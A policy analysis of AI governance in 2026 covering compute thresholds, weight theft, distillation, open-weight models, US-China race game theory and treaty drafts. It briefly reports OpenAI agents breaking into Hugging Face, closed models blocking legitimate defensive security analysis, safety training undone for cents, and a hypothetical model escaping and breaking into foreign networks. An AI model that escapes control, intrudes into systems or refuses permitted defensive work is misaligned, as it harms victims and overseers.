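| | Operations needed, falling 3-fold a year | Time on 750 chips | Operations needed, falling 60-fold a year | Time on 750 chips |
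|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | about 11 years | 10²⁶ | about 11 years |
| In one year | 3 × 10²⁵ | about 3.5 years | 2 × 10²⁴ | about 2 months |
| In two years | 10²⁵ | about 14 months | 3 × 10²² | about 26 hours |

The estimates differ too much to plan around a particular date. A threshold set today would remain useful for a few years at the low rate, but at the high rate it would be obsolete before most federal regulations could take effect. Either rate would be a problem for the FRONTIER Act, because officials could not lower its threshold.

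Better algorithms weaken export controls less if the only aim is to stay ahead of China, because American developers benefit from them too, and a company with ten times as many chips can still train a bigger model. But a lead over China does not stop a model of a given ability from becoming cheaper every year. If that ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, more and more people will be able to afford a model that can cause one.

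Governments could respond by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller groups of chips. Monitoring would become more intrusive with each reduction, and Barnett thinks it would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model. Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many small sites, each below the limit. Barnett therefore expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require a government to restrict some research as well as chips. That might be manageable while relatively few people can advance frontier AI, since officials could keep track of them, but it would be far harder once AI systems can do the research themselves.

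Chip controls are also much better at stopping people from training a model than from using it. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train and then run on only a few.

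## Controls on stolen, published and imitated models

Containing a finished model means controlling every copy of a file that is easy to carry. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could copy that much data off-site in about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3, which the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and need just over three hours to transfer.

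Whoever received the file would not need a data centre to run the model. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Eight chips is about 1 percent of the number a Chinese company can rent at one site before the November rule applies.

A developer that decided its model was too dangerous could delete it, but could not prove that it had. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and engineers save many earlier versions. Barnett points out that even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors would have to watch the developer indefinitely, and they would be too late if someone had copied the weights before they arrived. Barnett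 therefore thinks governments would need far fewer resources to stop developers from training such a model than to contain it afterwards.

### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

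| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought that level five was not yet achievable and would probably take help from national security agencies.

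Developers disclose too little for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it expected to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that singled it out. That seems to put it between levels two and three. Companies may have improved their security since then, but a frontier model is the kind of target a state would single out.

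One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes about nine days to copy out, which gives security staff time to notice. But Davis Brown and colleagues found in 2026 that thieves could compress weights at least sixteenfold with little loss of quality, which would cut the nine days to about 14 hours.

The June 2026 national security memorandum told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the head of the NSA and other officials to work on protecting frontier models from theft and copying. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, they are to work with "willing private-sector companies". The government could warn developers about particular foreign operations, help them vet staff and test their security by trying to break in.

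A voluntary programme will probably not get companies to security level four or five. Strict security slows research, because fewer people can work with the weights and every experiment takes longer to approve. Few companies will therefore adopt it unless a law makes their competitors do the same. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report stolen weights would help officials respond to a theft but would not undo it.

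### Distillation

An imitator can distil a model by training on its answers, without stealing the weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) explains that distilling a competitor's model is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is valuable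 training material. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out. That is long enough to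 collect answers for the last stages of training, but not to build a model from scratch. Moonshot credits K3's performance to original changes in its design.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. Its spokesperson said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

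Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. But its evidence is fairly specific. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Chinese researchers have also described the practice. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

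It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

The US government has so far responded mostly by sharing information and making threats. In April, the White House promised to help companies share what they knew and detect the copying (Bloomberg, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*, 2026). In July, Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any open-weight developer over distillation. Blacklisting would make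 it harder for a developer to buy American chips, but it would do little to stop a developer that already used false accounts from querying American models.

The companies' own defences seem to have achieved more. In October, Anthropic said it had cut the amount of reasoning imitators could extract by 90 to 99 percent, partly by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that such safeguards helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. They also slowed Moonshot, which began copying from Google's and Meta's models instead. One company's defences therefore partly shift the problem to its competitors, which is a good argument for a common standard that the government helps enforce.

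The three agencies also advised developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected imitators. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic puts its detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, but that could still mean up to a thousand mistakes per million cases. Blocking an account is more honest, because a legitimate customer would know about it and could complain.

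### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody needs to steal or imitate a model if its developer has published the weights. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China. CAISI judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to be probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and rated it about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025. UK AISI compared models' hacking ability in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* did the same in October.

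| Measured by | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability, so the gap may be closing, though Epoch AI's October figure isn't clear evidence of this. The shorter estimates may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

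Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models lag 4 to 10 months behind it, one would match its hacking ability between August 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because UK AISI considers Mythos one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. But even the longest of these estimates would give hospitals and small banks only 10 months from the announcement to fix their software.

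### The dispute over publishing weights

People who want to restrict publication argue that it spreads the risks of today's most advanced models to everyone within months, and that nobody can undo it. A published model's safeguards offer little protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service, so closed models can have the same weakness, although OpenAI can withdraw the service. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help users write code to exploit software flaws, so a thief or terrorist would not always need to retrain a model.

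Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that officials accepted Fable 5 because a program screens its requests, and that users of an open-weight model could leave such a program out. He expects the risks of today's frontier models to reach models that run on consumer hardware unless somebody intervenes.

Defenders of open weights reply that the same models help people protect themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because the closed models it tried had blocked the work, according to Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,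 it didn’t*. He says hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. He seems right about hospitals, which have far less technical expertise than Hugging Face.

Restriction could also concentrate power. If only a few companies may hold the best models, they and the officials who supervise them decide who else can use the models and on what terms. Leicht thinks this is already happening, through a secret framework and lists of trusted partners, and that each new scare will justify another control. In a public letter on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies defended open weights as a source of competition. In another letter that week, the start-up investor Y Combinator cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

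Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. According to a *New York Times* report cited by The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI have privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. OpenAI, however, also signed a public letter supporting open weights.

A ban on publishing model weights would also hinder safety research. Outside researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings or to test whether its safeguards survive retraining. A company that only sells access to its model can refuse to share the weights, and has a reason to if the results might embarrass it. A ban limited to the most dangerous models would leave researchers many weaker models to study, but their findings might not hold for the strongest ones.

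The last objection is that if the US holds back, people will use Chinese models instead. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, so they will build on whichever open ones they can get. This has largely happened already. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40 percent of new adapted models on Hugging Face. Gomes adds that if governments cut off access without offering an alternative, people will get models through unsupervised channels.

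These objections are strong against a general ban, since most open-weight models are useful and far from able to cause mass harm. They are much weaker against testing the few most capable models before publication. Tech Policy Press takes roughly this position, opposing both bans and any exemption from rules on reducing risk. If a test showed that a model could help somebody start a pandemic, more competition among start-ups wouldn't justify publishing it. It is hard to find a test that both sides trust, and the classified threshold in the June order won't provide one.

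### American restrictions while China publishes

The Trump administration has considered much stronger measures against Chinese open models than it has taken. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials, including Bessent and Lutnick, debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off for now when technology companies objected. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that officials have also considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to meet security requirements and accept liability. The August framework, which leaves open models out of its reviews, also states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

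Congress has concentrated on what the government uses. The China FIREWALL Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would ban federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of this year's defence act would place similar limits on the Pentagon, including on models substantially derived from Chinese ones. These measures could protect agencies from hidden flaws and dependence on a rival, but they would not stop criminals from downloading Chinese models such as GLM-5.2.

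A ban on private use would have much the same weakness, because hackers would still get the models from a server abroad after law-abiding companies had stopped using them. Officials would also have to decide when a model stops being Chinese, for instance if an American start-up has improved it and a European company hosts the result.

The US government could instead forbid American developers to publish dangerous models. For now, this would barely change what an attacker can download, because the best open models are Chinese. It would matter if an American company were about to publish a better one. That is realistic, since Nvidia is backing Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. A narrow rule would therefore be a useful precaution, though it might face a First Amendment challenge.

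*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The United States can interfere with Chinese models before they are published by limiting access to US chips and to the answers of US models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that defences against distillation should affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on renting chips should have a major impact on the large training runs behind new flagship models.

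Both would delay publication without preventing it. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, which would add about three months to the lag. Other Chinese developers might publish in the meantime, and Moonshot is already trying to rent chips in Europe. Three months would still help people repairing software, but would hardly be enough to solve a problem like loss of control.

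American restrictions would achieve much more if China also held back its strongest models. It might do so under draft export controls from October, which Shivam (2026) describes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

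## Whether the United States and China would both hold back

China would lose some influence by keeping its best models at home. Slowing down AI development is a much bigger risk for either country, because the other might keep going and win. A simple example from game theory shows that whether the risk is worth taking depends a lot on how dangerous each government thinks the race is.

### A race in numbers

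Suppose each country decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. For illustration, say winning is worth 10, losing 2, and a catastrophe 0 to both. If both hold back, they share the technology safely and each gets 6. If both race, each has an even chance of 10 or 2, which averages 6 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe.

If racing brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a country whose rival holds back has an expected value of 9 from racing and 6 from holding back. If its rival races, those values fall to 5.4 and 1.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5.4, although both would get 6 if they held back.

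At 50 percent, a country that races alone gets only 5, so neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival is racing gets 3 by racing too and 1 by holding back. This is a coordination game, in which both countries prefer the same outcome but might not reach it.

| What the countries do | Payoffs at 10% danger | Payoffs at 50% danger |
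|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 9 for the racer, 1.8 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5.4 each | 3 each |

With these values, sharing becomes better than racing alone only when the chance of disaster exceeds 40 percent. At Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance of things going very badly, racing alone would still be worth 7.5, compared with 6 for sharing. If sharing were worth 8, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. Governments could therefore make restraint more attractive by improving what each side gets from it, even if their fears stayed the same.

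Even if both countries put the danger above 40 percent, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back. At 50 percent danger, a country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. At 80 percent, a one in six chance is enough. Fear can partly make up for a lack of trust, but both governments have to feel it. If China puts the danger at 50 percent and the United States puts it at 10, the United States will race, and China will do better by racing too. The same is true if the positions are reversed, so persuading Washington would not be enough if Beijing remained unconvinced.

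The example assumes that two racers are no more likely than one to cause a catastrophe. But each might take more risks to keep up with the other. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent with one racer and more than about 83 percent with two, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced, though few officials are likely to believe the risks are that high.

It also assumes that the countries are evenly matched. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning a two-sided race and the danger were 10 percent, it could expect about 7.6 from the race, compared with 6 from mutual restraint. China could expect only about 3.2 from the race. The United States would then have no interest in an agreement, even one it trusted completely, unless it put the danger above roughly 29 percent. Trump describes the situation in a similar way. After the September summit, he said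 that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a more general version for RAND. Each country develops AI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still has some chance, x, of finishing first, but it is less than half. Both countries will accelerate, whatever they expect of each other, if

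(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the improvement in its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 2.4, and in a coordination game, as in the simpler example, if it is above 2.4. However, somebody always builds AGI eventually in RAND's model, so holding back means developing it more carefully.

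Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, with some benefit from ordinary AI progress along the way. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, this threat can keep both at the baseline, provided that they benefit more in the meantime from mutual caution than from mutual acceleration. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats has less future cooperation to lose.

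Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation can last if both governments think the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and if each can check what the other is doing. They don't estimate A, B or c, so we can't use the model to determine which game the United States and China are playing. They also assume that both governments see the same risks, which is doubtful when Trump says he has no concerns about extinction.

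Another complication is that the country in second place might benefit from the first one's work. If Chinese developers can copy much of an American model within months, second place is worth almost as much as first, and both countries have less reason to hurry. They have more reason to hurry if the first superintelligence would let its owner shut down every competitor.

### Winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up some of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

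Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt this. The United States might lose the race. China might attack before the United States won, or reject American terms afterwards. An American monopoly could also help someone seize power at home. Aschenbrenner assumed that the government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but the current administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right aims.

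The last objection seems the most damaging, because a lead only improves safety if its owner is willing to give some of it up. Officials who justify moving fast each year by the need to stay ahead will find that hard. Still, one advantage of Aschenbrenner's plan over the alternatives is that it doesn't require China's consent. If an agreement proves impossible, a country with a year's lead has more choices than one with a month's.

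### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that rival powers deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country might begin with covert cyberattacks on a rival's training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres.

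Sabotage is attractive because it could deter officials who don't fear losing control. In the earlier example, racing alone is worth 9 when the danger is 10 percent. If the rival's sabotage worked half the time and left the racer with 2 when it did, the average would fall to 5.5, and holding back would be the better choice.

This leaves out the risk of war, which is the main problem. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. A threat to attack would be more believable if one country's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed, since its rival might then risk nuclear war to avoid permanent defeat. But nobody can measure AI capability the way they can count missile silos with satellites, and by the time the evidence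 was clear, it might be too late to act.

A country that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide, bury or spread out its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to check. Sabotage might work as a last resort that makes both sides more willing to negotiate, but it looks too dangerous to rely on for years.

### Promising not to abuse a victory

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the fear that would lead China to attack or cut corners. The paper uses "restraint" to mean that the United States would try to convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could still develop that AI without slowing down.

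A bare promise wouldn't be very credible, so they look for costly signals, which a government with aggressive plans would be less willing to send. A government could, for example, make a public commitment that would damage its reputation if broken. It could also give what they call "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make an attack on another country's survival very difficult or impossible, whatever a later president wanted. One option they list is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

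Patell and Guest acknowledge that an aggressive government could behave well until it had overwhelming power and then break its word, because the gains might far outweigh any damage to its reputation. They also note that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Even a sincere government could change its mind or lose an election, so China can't assume that a commitment from this president will bind the next one.

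They answer that the promise doesn't have to be completely convincing. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give one country decisive power, or that the United States is about to get it. If so, being modestly more confident about American intentions might be enough to prevent a war. There is also a precedent, since at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win.

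In the earlier example, suppose a believable promise raised the value of losing from 2 to 5. At 50 percent danger, a country would then need to be about 56 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, instead of 67 percent. That would help, but it wouldn't stop the race by itself. The promise would also do nothing about loss of control, since an uncontrollable system would not be bound by its owner's promises.

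### Negotiating, or at least sharing safety research

Of these strategies, only negotiation aims directly at mutual restraint. But each country must be able to detect cheating, perhaps through inspections that neither has yet accepted, and detection gets harder as algorithms improve.

Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety research could succeed even if talks on limits failed. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

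The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful, but making an AI system better at following instructions can make it more useful to an army. Governments would need to choose carefully what to share. Methods for testing whether a model deceives its developers are probably easier to share than methods for training a more obedient one.

### Is China racing?

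Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when the US government fears a rival. Rendall and colleagues warn that this narrative could provoke such a race.

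Some of China's behaviour fits this view. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government determined to be first would presumably want as many good chips as it could get, though Beijing may care more about building up China's own chip suppliers. Abraham and colleagues also note signs that China is more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models.

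But some evidence, particularly from companies, points the other way. DeepSeek's founder has long described AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Chinese developers have also rented large amounts of computing power abroad and, according to American agencies, copied American models on an industrial scale. In October, China drafted export controls on AI, the kind of technology control that Rendall and colleagues found missing, although the draft might never take effect.

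China's shortage of chips makes this hard to interpret. A country that lacks the hardware to race will look restrained whatever its leaders want. One would also expect the side that is behind to call for caution, as China's leaders have, because in the example above the weaker country gains most from mutual restraint, even when the danger is low.

Several Chinese companies are probably trying to build superintelligence, and the government probably supports them without having made it an overriding national goal. If so, China's leaders could still hold back without abandoning a public commitment. But nobody outside the leadership can be sure of this, and the government might choose differently if it had more chips.

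### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The governments gave more detail after Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written statements, which are nearly identical. Both say the countries have agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council said "in November". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish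 AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement says "AI".

Neither statement contains a promise to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up its AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more.

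If an American model escaped and broke into Chinese networks, a quick warning through the incident channel might stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date, and that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

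Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the talks would also aim to share good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. The two governments gave quite different accounts of what the presidents had settled.

Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also promised more cooperation on AI. The American account came mostly from interviews and press remarks. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations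 for safety purposes", provided the rules didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. Yet at the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Bessent announced the most specific result on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

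| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Yes, from both |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, from both, without operating details |
| General safety of AI | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | More cooperation, with AI under human control | In the Chinese readout |
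| Military decisions | Humans always involved | Not in the written readout | No |

The military understanding is also ambiguous. In the same sentence, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the start of a large operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Seven weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

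Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a statement and China's official summary echoed it.

These commitments don't limit the training of more powerful models, so they don't change what either country could gain by racing. Trump's remark about brakes may matter more to Chinese planners than the dialogue does, because it gives them reason to expect the United States to race. In the example above, that expectation would lead China to race too, even if it put the danger at 50 percent.

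The dialogue could still help if it gave both governments the same evidence about the danger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month. They could publish a list of incidents that each country must report, including any case of a model escaping its developer's control. This would not slow either country down, so a refusal would suggest that an agreement on slowing down is still far off.

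## What an agreement would contain and how it would be checked

An agreement to stop the race would be much longer than a shared list of incidents, which could fit on one page, because each government would want to check almost everything the other promised. The fullest published draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids anyone to build superintelligence until researchers can do it safely, which might take decades. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet.

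### The MIRI draft

The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could retrain older models with up to 10²³ operations. Dozens of those models were already trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public.

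The main limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and DeepSeek exceeded that limit in 2024 with a model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medicine.

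Within 120 days, each country would have to house every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) at a site declared to the coalition. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them and use them remotely. Sixteen chips could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so a cluster below the limit could not easily break the main rule. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan makes most of these chips but is unlikely to be a party, so the draft suggests a side arrangement like the one that already lets international inspectors visit its nuclear plants.

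The limits on research are the most controversial part. The coalition would ban or supervise work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Applied work such as drug discovery could continue. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that a cap on computing would fail without these limits, because better algorithms steadily increase what developers can do with the computing allowed. Some improvements also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

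The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto decisions by the council's technical staff. Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips from its members. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first, and other members could eventually disrupt its project. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher listed destroying infrastructure as one option. These threats might deter a small country, but between two nuclear powers, the main penalty for cheating would probably be that the other side started racing again.

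The draft lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Events have since weakened that assumption. If Amodei is right that AI now helps build its successors, an agreement signed today would also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive monitoring and might be impossible.

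### Plan A and smaller first steps

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 but stop AI development for only part of that time. As Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. All new training stops for a time. After long negotiations, it resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but lets them keep the weights private.

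The governments then jointly raise a ceiling on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and have AI systems at that level work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

MIRI would stop much of the research that the AI Futures Project would publish. Publication lets each country see what the other has discovered and makes it harder for a company to hide a dangerous method, but it also gives better algorithms to anyone with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk for algorithms. It would not publish model weights, because a covert project that obtained a strong enough model might reach superintelligence within months.

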